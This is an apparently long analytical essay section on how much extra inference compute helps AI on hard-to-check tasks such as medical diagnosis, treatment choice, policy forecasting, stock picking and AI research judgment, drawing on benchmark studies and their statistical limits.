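In medicine, people find out whether an answer was right at very different speeds. A blood test can settle a question within hours, and a pathologist who examines a tissue sample can settle one within days. The effect of a treatment may take years to appear, and some advice has no agreed right answer. If the weak form of the claim is correct, the same model should gain different amounts from extra compute on each kind of work:

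| Medical work | When the answer arrives | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause of sudden chest pain with quick tests | Within hours, while the system is still working | Steady gains, because each result can redirect the search |
| A diagnosis that pathology later confirms | Days or weeks later, often after the system has answered | Moderate gains in use, and larger ones through training on confirmed cases |
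| Choosing a long-term treatment | After years, and only for the treatment the patient received | Small gains once the model has recalled the evidence and corrected its slips |
| Advice, such as how to explain a risk to a patient | Never with certainty, since people have to judge it | Small gains unless someone builds a good judge |

HealthBench belongs in the last row. Its flat curve matches the prediction, but the noisy grader makes it weak evidence.

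### A panel of simulated doctors

Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO works on the first two kinds of problem. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) described an early version, and *Science* published the study of a later one on 22 October 2026. A single language model plays a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and updates it after each finding. The second chooses up to three tests per round that would best distinguish between them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it. The fourth looks for cheaper ways to get the same information, and the fifth checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent. The panel then asks the patient questions, orders tests or, if it is certain enough, commits to a diagnosis.

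To test the system, the Microsoft team turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. Each one starts with two or three sentences about the patient. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and releases a finding only when the system or a human doctor asks for it. If someone orders a test that isn't in the file, the gatekeeper generates a plausible result, because answering "not available", as it did in early trials, revealed that the doctor was on the wrong track. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if the patient's treatment would be largely the same under either diagnosis. Physicians also graded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with the third model on only five.

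According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 percent of the difficult cases. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36 percent with textbooks and online references, and 22 percent without them. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent. The physicians were mostly generalists working alone, but a hospital would refer many of the difficult cases to specialists. The simulations also can't show whether patients would have been better off.

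### What larger budgets added

The model's computation cost only about 15 cents per case in the 2025 version. A hundred times as much computation would have cost $15, compared with the $300 that Nori and colleagues charged for a single doctor's visit. The tests are the expensive part of the budget. The table shows accuracy on the difficult cases and the estimated cost of tests and visits. The figures for GPT-5 and the physicians come from 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese article on the *Science* study.

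| Who made the diagnosis | Accuracy | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel using o3, limited test budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Panel using o3, no limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels using o3, one final choice | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| Panel using GPT-5, limited test budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |
| Panel using GPT-5, no limit | 83.2% | $5,430 |
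| Physicians with references | 36% | $4,725 |

For the panel using o3, spending twice as much on tests raised accuracy by 2.0 percentage points. Running several panels independently and having another panel choose the final diagnosis added 3.6 more, or about 11 of the 304 cases. But each panel ordered its own tests, so this step used more tests as well as more compute, and it's unclear which helped.

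The panel did better than the same model alone and ordered cheaper tests. The 3.3-point improvement with o3 could be due to chance, but the average gain across models from several companies was 11 points, and weaker models gained most. The debate probably used more tokens than a model working alone. Nori and colleagues report no test that gave a single model the same number of tokens, so the gain might come from extra thinking, the division into roles, or both.

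### New information and checks

Much of what a diagnostic system gets for its budget is new information rather than checks on its answers. A new finding can suggest a diagnosis the system had not considered, even if nothing ever confirms that diagnosis.

One case involved both new information and a check. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 treated an antibiotic as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and gave a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered which poisons a patient could find in a hospital and asked about hand sanitiser. The patient admitted drinking it, and a test for toxic alcohols was then used to check the diagnosis. The panel's total cost was $795.

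Because of this mixture, MAI-DxO's high scores are not clean evidence that extra compute helps where answers can be checked. A system that asks better questions would improve even if it could never test its conclusion. A study of emergency patients by Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center is compatible with this. The researchers gave an OpenAI model the patient's history, so it didn't have to work out what to ask. Its lead over physicians was much smaller than MAI-DxO's, at 67 to 55 percent, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), although the models, cases and scoring also differed.

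However, information alone doesn't ensure a correct diagnosis. GPT-4o spent $2,745 per case on tests and visits and was right 49.3 percent of the time, while the panel using o3 spent less and was right 79.9 percent of the time.

A test also can't confirm a disease that nobody suspects. In another of the difficult cases, a patient had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 on its own pursued nerve disorders. MAI-DxO connected the symptoms with earlier stomach surgery and a diet with little fruit, and a simple vitamin C test confirmed scurvy. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which models named the final diagnosis accurately but did worse at listing the possible ones. Extra compute could raise coverage here by adding diseases to the list.

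A longer list of possible diseases leads to more false alarms, because medical tests are imperfect verifiers. If a system tests for 30 diseases that the patient doesn't have, and each test is wrongly positive 2 percent of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 45 percent (if the errors are independent). All the patients in the journal cases were ill, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would find a disease that wasn't there.

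### Longer thinking on medical questions

Exam questions let researchers study the effect of extra compute when a model gets no new information. In *m1*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small models on worked solutions to medical questions and varied how long the models could think. Accuracy rose without any external check up to about 4,000 tokens and could fall beyond that. The researchers also tried to extend the thinking by inserting the word "Wait" whenever a model was about to stop. This helped the models double-check their answers, but it improved results little overall and turned some right answers into wrong ones.

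Huang, Wu and colleagues had adapted this method from *s1*, whose accuracy on competition mathematics was highest at about 7,300 tokens. Neither model could consult an answer key, so an external check doesn't explain the difference. They attribute it to missing medical knowledge. A model that has learned the wrong effect of a drug will probably start from the same error each time. With the same 1,000 training examples, a model with 32 billion parameters averaged 68.2 percent accuracy, compared with 57.8 percent for one with 7 billion. Part of that gain may come from better reasoning rather than more knowledge.

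The 4,000-token limit probably doesn't apply to current models. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking can help a model recover facts it has stored but can't recall directly. Large models have stored far more of these facts.

A test with a newer model covers too narrow a range of compute to settle whether extra compute helps in medicine. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 audit patient records at three effort levels. The highest level used 72 percent more compute than the lowest, but the verdicts were no more accurate or better documented. That increase is less than one doubling, and on the benchmarks in AISI's comparison, a doubling added at most 3.5 points on average. A gain of that size would be hard to detect with 148 cases.

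The benchmark's developers suspect that the model's difficulty was in finding the relevant entries and telling the possible verdicts apart. Opus 4.8 got all three attempts wrong in 36 percent of cases where the right verdict was that the record lacked the necessary evidence, compared with only 4 percent of cases where the right verdict was yes. More attempts would rarely correct such a consistent error.

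Better guidance during reasoning seems to extend the gains from extra compute. In *MedCoast* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B answered biomedical questions either by voting among independent attempts or through a search in which a trained scorer rated the steps. Voting levelled off early, while the guided search kept improving with larger token budgets. Both methods used the same model and questions, so the result supports the weak form, although the search also differs from voting in that it builds on partial answers.

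### Choosing a treatment for nine years

Suppose a 62-year-old woman has osteoporosis, which weakens the bones, and needs a treatment plan for the next nine years. In each three-year period she could take one of five drugs or none, which gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 plans. A model could write an argument for every plan with little compute. A program could then discard the plans that her kidney function rules out or that conflict with her other medicines. If 40 remain, the best is the one that makes her least likely to break a bone.

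If a model generates 40 treatment plans for a patient, it has no information that would let it identify the best one. She will follow only one, so nobody will see how the other 39 would have turned out. Even her own result provides almost no evidence about the plan she follows. If one plan carries a 12 percent risk of a fracture and another carries 14 percent, she will most likely have no fracture under either. A trial would need about 4,400 patients on each plan for nine years to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference.

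Longer thinking can still help the model recall existing trials and apply them to the patient's case. Beyond that, searching through more plans mainly gives an LLM judge more chances to pick one that only sounds convincing.

### Substitutes for the final outcome

Doctors also avoid the nine-year wait by measuring bone density after a year or two, and a search could use the predicted density as its score. Bone density is a biomarker, a measurement that stands in for the outcome a patient cares about, and it can mislead badly. In a four-year trial published in 1990, Lawrence Riggs and colleagues gave 202 women with osteoporosis either sodium fluoride or a placebo, along with calcium. Fluoride raised the density of the lower spine by 35 percent but didn't significantly reduce spinal fractures, and the women who took it had 72 fractures elsewhere, compared with 24 in the placebo group. A search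 for the plan with the highest bone density could easily have chosen fluoride. Biomarkers are safer for the kinds of treatment where researchers have already compared them with outcomes, but a wide search may consider other kinds.

Simulated patients respond within seconds, and a system can consult thousands at once. For diagnosis, the simulator can use a case file that contains the right answer. Physicians reviewed 508 responses from one such simulator, the gatekeeper, and found eight possible problems and no case in which it had given away the diagnosis. But it invents missing results to fit the rest of the case, so its patients may be less confusing than real ones. For treatment, a case file shows only what happened under the treatment the patient received. The simulator has to predict the effects of other treatments from assumptions about the disease, and a search for better treatments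 will favor any that look good only because those assumptions are wrong.

Trial registries, public databases where researchers record their trials and often the results, contain real outcomes. But many trials exclude older and sicker patients, and a model can look through so many subgroups that some will show an effect by chance. If a drug does nothing and the model examines 20 independent subgroups at the usual 5 percent threshold, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will look significant. ISIS-2, a large trial of aspirin after heart attacks, showed the problem in 1988 by dividing patients by star sign. Aspirin clearly saved lives overall, but it appeared slightly harmful for people born under Gemini or Libra.

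### Where larger budgets should help first

Emergency diagnosis should benefit soonest from extra inference compute, because scans and laboratory results can come back while the system is still working. The cost, delay and risk of the tests will probably limit the benefit before the price of compute does. Narrow tasks that a program can check, such as screening a prescription for dangerous drug combinations, should also benefit.

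For diagnoses that pathology later confirms, the gains should come mostly through training, since each confirmed case can serve as an answer key. Training against known answers may not work better than imitation, however. The 7-billion-parameter version of HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model trained with a verifier on 40,000 problems with known answers, averaged 57.5 percent. The m1 model of the same size scored 57.8 percent after imitating 1,000 worked solutions, though the training data differed. The gains should be smallest for long-term treatment and general advice until there are better substitutes for the outcome.

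Microsoft's next study will test MAI-DxO on patients in an emergency department waiting room, as Lapid reported in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). The system will judge how urgently each patient needs care, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'. Agreement with physicians is another substitute for patients' actual outcomes. Recording which patients got worse over the following day would be a better check and still quick.

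A direct test of the prediction would run one model on both emergency diagnosis and long-term treatment, varying its inference compute at least a hundredfold on each. To test long-term treatment without waiting years, researchers could describe long trials whose results appeared after the model's training data ended, and ask it which treatment did better. The model would have no access to the results while it worked, but the researchers could grade every answer. The prediction would be wrong if accuracy on these trials rose with compute as steeply as accuracy on emergency cases. It would also be wrong if emergency diagnosis stopped improving at the same small amount of compute whether or not the model could see the results of the tests it ordered.

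## Policy advice and forecasting

A city considering a driving charge may wait as long for results as the patient with osteoporosis. It also has far fewer cases to learn from, because it can adopt only one version of the charge at a time, while a medical trial can compare thousands of patients. Working from home and other changes also affect traffic, so even a careful count of cars doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the charge. People who accept the count may still disagree about whether the policy succeeded.

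The council's memo will mix claims that events can test with claims that they can't:

| Kind of claim | Example | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Factual forecast | Fewer than 40,000 cars a day will enter the centre in 2029 | Count the cars in 2029 |
| Causal estimate | The charge will cut that number by 15 percent | Compare with similar places or periods without a charge |
| Value judgment | Quieter streets are worth the cost to commuters | None |

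More compute can help a model with the value judgment by letting it work out who would gain and who would lose, but no later event can prove the memo's priorities right or wrong.

Causal estimates are easy to confuse with conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if some condition holds. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) explains the difference using elections, and it also applies to traffic. Suppose councils mostly introduce charges where traffic is growing fast. A model could then correctly forecast that traffic will grow more in cities with a new charge than in cities without one, even if every charge keeps traffic lower than it would otherwise have been.

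Extra compute might help separate the two. A model could forecast traffic with and without the charge for every combination of background conditions, such as a recession or a new rail line. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which would exhaust a human forecaster but which an AI system could handle easily. According to Alexander, at least one company tries something like this, but there are no studies of how well it works. The method also misses any cause the model leaves out. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on plain ones.

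### How accurate AI forecasts are

Plain forecasts of political and economic events have a much better record. Because such events are uncertain, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) argues for scoring the probabilities a forecaster gives instead of marking answers right or wrong. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

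A single outcome is a very noisy check of a forecast. If an event's true chance is 60 percent, a forecast of 70 percent will score better than the correct forecast of 60 percent more often than not, because the event usually happens. It would take about 750 independent questions of this kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting which forecaster was better, and a council makes few decisions that are so alike.

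The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI systems and professional forecasters answer the same questions before the outcomes are known. It combines the ten best bots into one team and ten professionals into another. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots trailed by 20.03 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer, neither of which is statistically significant. The best individual forecasters are still human, but the number of professionals ahead of every bot fell from nine of the ten in the spring to four in the summer.

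Results from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, are similar but harder to interpret. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute acknowledges the same limitation and planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn.

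Half of the questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and forecasters on the main leaderboard could see the market probability. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how well they would have done by submitting that probability unchanged. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than copying would have, and none clearly did better after a correction for the number of tests. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the market probability and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always answering 50 percent earns 50. Copying would have earned 70.9. No market covers the traffic effects of the council's charge, so scores that depend on market probabilities overstate how much help the council can expect.

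The forecasts also cover short periods. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions with known outcomes are mostly those with the shortest horizons, and the Metaculus questions resolve within months. Skill at predicting next quarter's car deliveries may not extend to predicting traffic in five years.

### What more reasoning and search add

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from January to March 2026 one day at a time and had agents predict 330 events without a list of possible answers. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose with each step in reasoning effort up to "high", but the top setting brought no further improvement. Nobody could check a forecast when the model made it, so these gains are further evidence against the strong form of the claim.

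Part of that gain comes from new information, because the model also used its tools much more at high effort. When GPT-5.5 forecast each event a day in advance, it was twice as accurate with repeated searches as with a single query. In the replay, its accuracy was 24.8 percent with daily news and 17.9 percent without it.

Metaculus ran two pairs of bots with the same prompt and news service, which comes closer to isolating the effect of extra thinking. GPT-5.2 scored 8.62 points at high effort and 6.47 at its default, relative to other Metaculus bots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.94 with more thinking and 6.20 with less. Both differences are small compared with the uncertainty in each score.

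A good procedure can provide some of the benefits of a large inference budget with less compute. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Low reasoning effort made the forecasts much worse when the model searched and reasoned freely, but effort mattered less when the model followed a method that breaks each question into parts.

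*AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's research, reports that forecasting-bot builders who won prizes made about 28 model calls per question, while the others made 7. This is only a correlation, and teams that pay for more calls probably also take more care over everything else.

The agents did not reliably learn from feedback on earlier questions. When Goel and colleagues started several models from the same poor set of forecasts, none improved enough to match the score for making no forecasts, even though feedback showed that their resolved forecasts were scoring badly. The models stayed too close to their starting forecasts.

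### Choosing stocks with more thought

Financial markets produce outcomes every day, yet more reasoning has shown no reliable benefit there. In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) had three small models (DeepSeek-Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) rank the same 100 American stocks on 241 trading days in 2024. Each model saw either past prices and trading data, news that named the companies, or the same news with the names removed, then scored every stock by its expected return over the next five trading days relative to the others.

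Chen and Wang used a fixed rule to turn the scores into a portfolio, buying the ten highest-scoring stocks and betting against the ten lowest. They varied only the reasoning effort. The experiment produced more than 800,000 predictions, but because stocks move together, they based their statistics on 241 daily differences in portfolio return.

After trading costs, low effort did better than the minimum setting in six of nine comparisons, one for each pairing of model and type of information, and worse in three. Chance could explain every difference. In a separate test with three runs on 48 of the dates, low effort reduced DeepSeek's return on the anonymised news by a statistically significant 0.09 percentage points a day. Over the full year, however, the return was slightly higher with low effort, so the result may not hold on other dates.

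The experiment can't show that reasoning is worthless to traders. Chen and Wang considered a gain of 0.0025 percentage points a day worthwhile, but even their most precise comparison could reliably detect only gains of about 0.062 points or more. A daily gain of 0.062 points adds up to roughly 16 percentage points over a year, which few professional investors could hope for.

The amount of thinking also varied widely. Judging from the token totals, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote fewer than 100 reasoning tokens per request at low effort to score 25 stocks. DeepSeek averaged about 22,000 with thinking on, so its results are a better test of whether thinking helps. On the 48 dates, DeepSeek earned less at maximum effort than with thinking off, whichever of the three types of information it was given, though these differences could also be due to chance.

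Newer models show a similarly irregular pattern when they design whole trading strategies. In *Quant-Arena* (2026), six of nine models scored best below their highest effort setting. GPT-6 Astra improved sharply at settings above "high", but mainly because it added a rule that kept the strategy in cash on most days. One such design choice can affect the score more than any gradual improvement in reasoning.

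Markets are a hard test of forecasting for two reasons. First, prices already reflect what other traders know. When a model correctly concludes from good news that a company is worth more, the price has usually already risen, so the model can profit only by noticing something others missed. Second, markets give plenty of feedback, but it is noisy, because unexpected events affect trading results far more than a small forecasting advantage does. A model that can't pick stocks may still give the council a useful traffic forecast, because the council doesn't need to beat a market.

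### Why averaging forecasts helps

Forecasts have one advantage over memos, which is that a system can average them without deciding which is best. Suppose that each forecast misses the true probability by a shared error b plus independent noise with standard deviation σ. The expected squared error of an average of n forecasts is

b² + σ²/n

If the shared error is 10 percentage points and the noise is 12, the typical error is 15.6 points for one forecast, 11.7 for the average of four and 10.7 for the average of ten, and it never falls below 10. Averaging needs no verifier because forecasts that are too high offset others that are too low, but a mistake that all the forecasts share remains, as judges' consistent errors do in selection.

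Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* that language models expected recent trends in individual stocks' returns to continue, although these returns tend to reverse.

The tournament results fit the formula. In spring 2026, the top bot alone scored 4.51 points below the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored about 2 points below them. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. Metaculus chose the strong teams by their results on other questions, so it had already partly checked them against past outcomes.

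Forecasters can also use past outcomes to reduce an error that their forecasts share. If events that bots give a 90 percent chance happen only 80 percent of the time, a formula can adjust future forecasts to correct for this. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a correction of this kind improved Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. The council would need a long record of similar forecasts with known outcomes to make such a correction.

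Averaging also loses value when forecasters copy one another. In *FutureSim*, three instances of a DeepSeek model made increasingly similar forecasts when they could see their combined forecast, while instances that worked separately made increasingly different ones.

### Asking experts to judge the advice

None of these tests shows whether a larger budget produces better policy advice. Experts gave good ratings to the public agencies' recommendations described earlier, but those ratings don't measure what extra compute would add. In *Are Frontier Reasoning Models useful on hard-to-verify problems?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in November, Dagon (2026) asked whether anyone had spent heavily on social or philosophical questions but got no replies, though one unanswered post is little evidence of how many such experiments exist.

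A good experiment would have one model write memos on the same 100 policy questions at budgets from 20,000 to 20 million tokens. Experts who didn't know the budgets would compare these memos with each other and with some by human analysts, all of similar length. Half the runs would use search tools and half would use a fixed set of documents, to separate the effect of better thinking from that of more information. Each memo would include numerical forecasts and causal estimates, which researchers could score later to see whether the memos experts preferred were also more accurate.

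Expert judges might not agree on which memo is better. Harford (2026) recalls in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly respected analysts fundamentally disagreed about the course of the cold war. If experts disagree this much, their verdict on a memo may depend mostly on who is on the panel. The experiment should therefore measure how often two experts prefer the same memo, and treat a flat curve as uninformative if they rarely agree.

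### Making more of policy checkable

Governments can test some policies before adopting them. A city can send different reminder letters to randomly chosen drivers and learn within weeks which gets more of them to pay. A model could write hundreds of letters, and the results would show which ideas to develop. Under the weak form of the claim, extra compute should bring early gains on questions like this. Randomising a charge across whole cities is much harder, and a result from one city may not apply to another with better trains.

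Pilot schemes can test larger changes. Stockholm charged drivers from January to July 2006, and traffic into and out of the inner city fell by about a fifth. Most of the lost traffic returned when the charge stopped, and traffic fell again after the city made the charge permanent in August 2007. This pattern is much stronger evidence that the charge reduced traffic than a single before-and-after comparison would be. But the trial took seven months to test one design, which is far too slow for choosing among 100.

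Past decisions offer many known outcomes at once, and developers can also use them for training. But a model may remember what happened or find it through search. Telling it to ignore what it knows doesn't work well. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a 52 percent gap in Brier scores when models had to pretend not to know the outcome. Researchers can avoid this problem by using only decisions made after the model's training ended, but few of those have known long-term effects. The record also contains only the policies that governments chose.

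Simulations can show what the alternatives would have done. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to test causal forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times, which gives them the true effect of that decision within the game. Real cities are more complicated, and a large search in a traffic simulator can find policies that work only because the simulator's assumptions about drivers are wrong. The same can happen with simulated patients. Replays of real news avoid invented behaviour, but Goel and colleagues note that they work only where the agent's actions don't change events, so they can't be used to test a policy.

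Even a good causal test of a policy does not settle the value judgment. After Stockholm's congestion charge pilot, voters who had all seen the same fall in traffic disagreed about whether to keep the charge. A narrow majority in the city voted to keep it, while voters in the surrounding municipalities that held their own referendums mostly opposed it.

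## Research judgment

An AI laboratory can try fifty designs in a week and keep the best one, but a city can't do that with its policies. AI research should therefore benefit more from extra inference compute than policy does. Some research choices, however, take months to show results.

Suppose a lab wonders whether removing near-duplicate documents from its training data would make its next model better at programming. The project has four parts, and a check becomes available at a different point for each:

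| Part of the research | Example | When the answer arrives | What the check costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executing a specified task | Write the program that finds near-duplicates | Within minutes | Almost nothing |
| Designing an experiment | Choose the model size, the comparison and the measure | After the experiment, or later if the result fails at a larger scale | At least one training run |
| Interpreting a result | Decide whether a one-point gain is real | After repeated or larger runs | Several more training runs |
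| Choosing what to work on | Put three people on duplicates for two months | Months later, and only for the chosen project | The whole project, plus the alternatives nobody tried |

Training a language model takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations. Training a billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens would take about 80 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, or about $170 at $2 an hour. A model 100 times larger, trained on 100 times as much text, costs 10,000 times as much, or $1.7 million. Testing a thousand ideas would cost $170,000 at the small scale and $1.7 billion at the large one. An agent can write up an idea for a few dollars, so testing ideas soon costs far more than producing them.

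The weak form of the claim predicts that extra inference compute will help most with execution. It should help somewhat with design and interpretation, where small trials are informative, and least with choosing a project.

### What OpenAI's agents complete

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often coding agents finish the tasks that its researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists the main figures, which count only success without human intervention:

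| Task | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August to mid-October) |
| Writing code that runs models for users | – | 25% (August to mid-October) |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March doesn't isolate better models.

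Agents do worst here on code, the standard example of checkable work. This contradicts a loose version of the common explanation, that AI does well wherever a program can grade the result. It is consistent with the weak form, which concerns how much extra compute adds, because a task can be easy to check and still so hard that agents usually fail. To test the weak form, OpenAI would have to run the same tasks at several token budgets.

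Code that serves models may also be harder to check than it looks. A test can quickly confirm that a program gives the right output for a few prompts, but only a realistic trial can show whether it stays fast and stable across thousands of chips, with requests of every length. The high score on monitoring, on the other hand, may come partly from runs where nothing went wrong. If 70 percent of runs have no problem, an agent that always reports no problem will be right 70 percent of the time.

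These figures are weak evidence about judgment. In an earlier report from September, also titled *Research acceleration*, OpenAI counted success only on tasks whose true outcome it could find, which leaves out much of the work that is hard to check. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and people still set the research priorities.

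### Twice as fast on well-specified tasks

While OpenAI counted completed tasks, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how quickly the resulting models improve. METR spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

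The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gives a ratio of 1.4.

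METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. If so, the 1.9 figure implies that progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

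The models improved on "well-specified" tasks, which come with clear instructions and a known way to grade the result. The finding therefore doesn't show whether the models' judgment has improved at the same pace, or who supplied the judgment behind the acceleration. Anthropic's researchers may have chosen the directions themselves and had agents carry them out faster. A lab that tries more ideas and keeps those that raise benchmark scores may also improve faster on benchmarks than on work that nobody scores.

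### Research tasks that people have to grade

Two weeks later, METR addressed part of this gap with new capability tests, some of which require judgment (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In one of these, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. This is realistic research because a good evaluation must measure something important that existing ones miss.

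METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Presumably a design can be competent without being useful to METR.

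Research judgment is improving, but nobody can say whether it is improving as fast as coding, because a change from one verbal category to another can't be converted into a rate. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Some older evidence suggests that weaker performance on a kind of task needn't mean slower progress on it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) rated tasks by how "messy" they were, for example whether the instructions were incomplete or the situation changed during the work. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on both kinds. However, even the messier tasks had a definite way to score the result, and choosing a research direction does not.

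### Predicting which idea will work

Choosing the better of two ideas is a small, measurable part of research judgment. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from published AI papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. The task was to predict from the descriptions alone which idea had done better on a set of benchmarks. The test contained 1,585 pairs from papers published after the base model's training data ended.

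OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, did no better than chance, even when it could look up related papers. A version of GPT-4.1 that was trained on about 6,000 older pairs and could do the same kind of search was right 77 percent of the time. On a smaller set of ideas about language processing, the trained model was right 64.4 percent of the time, compared with 48.9 percent for human experts.

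Thinking alone evidently helped o3 little, while training on known outcomes helped a great deal. The results of past experiments can therefore be used to check answers for this part of research judgment. The experts' result also shows that human judgment is easy to beat when people have only a description, though researchers normally choose among ideas in their own area and can run small trials first.

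Published papers are a biased sample because researchers rarely write up ideas that failed completely. The trained model's accuracy was 63.6 percent on unpublished ideas, some of them generated by AI. These models are well over a year old, and current ones may do better without special training.

If the true value of ideas and a judge's scores both follow bell curves, the scores of a judge that orders 64.4 percent of random pairs correctly have a correlation of about 0.44 with true value. For a judge that orders 77 percent correctly, the correlation is about 0.75. Choosing the highest-scored of 100 ideas with the first judge works about as well as fully testing four or five ideas at random and keeping the best. With the second judge, it works as well as testing about 20.

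The value of judgment depends largely on the price of an informative experiment. If a full test costs $170, even the better judge saves only a few thousand dollars, and the lab might as well run the experiments. If the test costs $1.7 million, that judge saves more than $30 million.

### How ideas fare once somebody carries them out

An AI-generated idea can impress experts who only read it. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 79 researchers reviewed ideas about language models without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. On a ten-point scale, they rated the AI ideas 5.64 for novelty on average and the human experts' ideas 4.84.

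These ratings were a poor check, however. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers in half, the two halves agreed on which ideas belonged at the top and which at the bottom only 56.1 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) describes a better check, in which 43 researchers carried out ideas from the same project. Each received a random idea from either an expert or the AI system, spent more than 100 hours on it and wrote a four-page paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

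Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure: novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their original lead, and on many measures the human ideas now scored higher. With only 43 projects, this reversal is less certain than the larger drop in the AI ideas' scores.

Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the first ratings had favoured the AI ideas too much. Getting the more reliable ratings took at least 4,300 hours of expert work for 43 ideas. Even these ratings were only experts' opinions of short papers. It would take longer to learn whether other researchers found the work useful.

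The AI system in these studies used a model from 2024, so the size of the drop may no longer apply. The method is still useful because it compares the same idea before and after the work is done.

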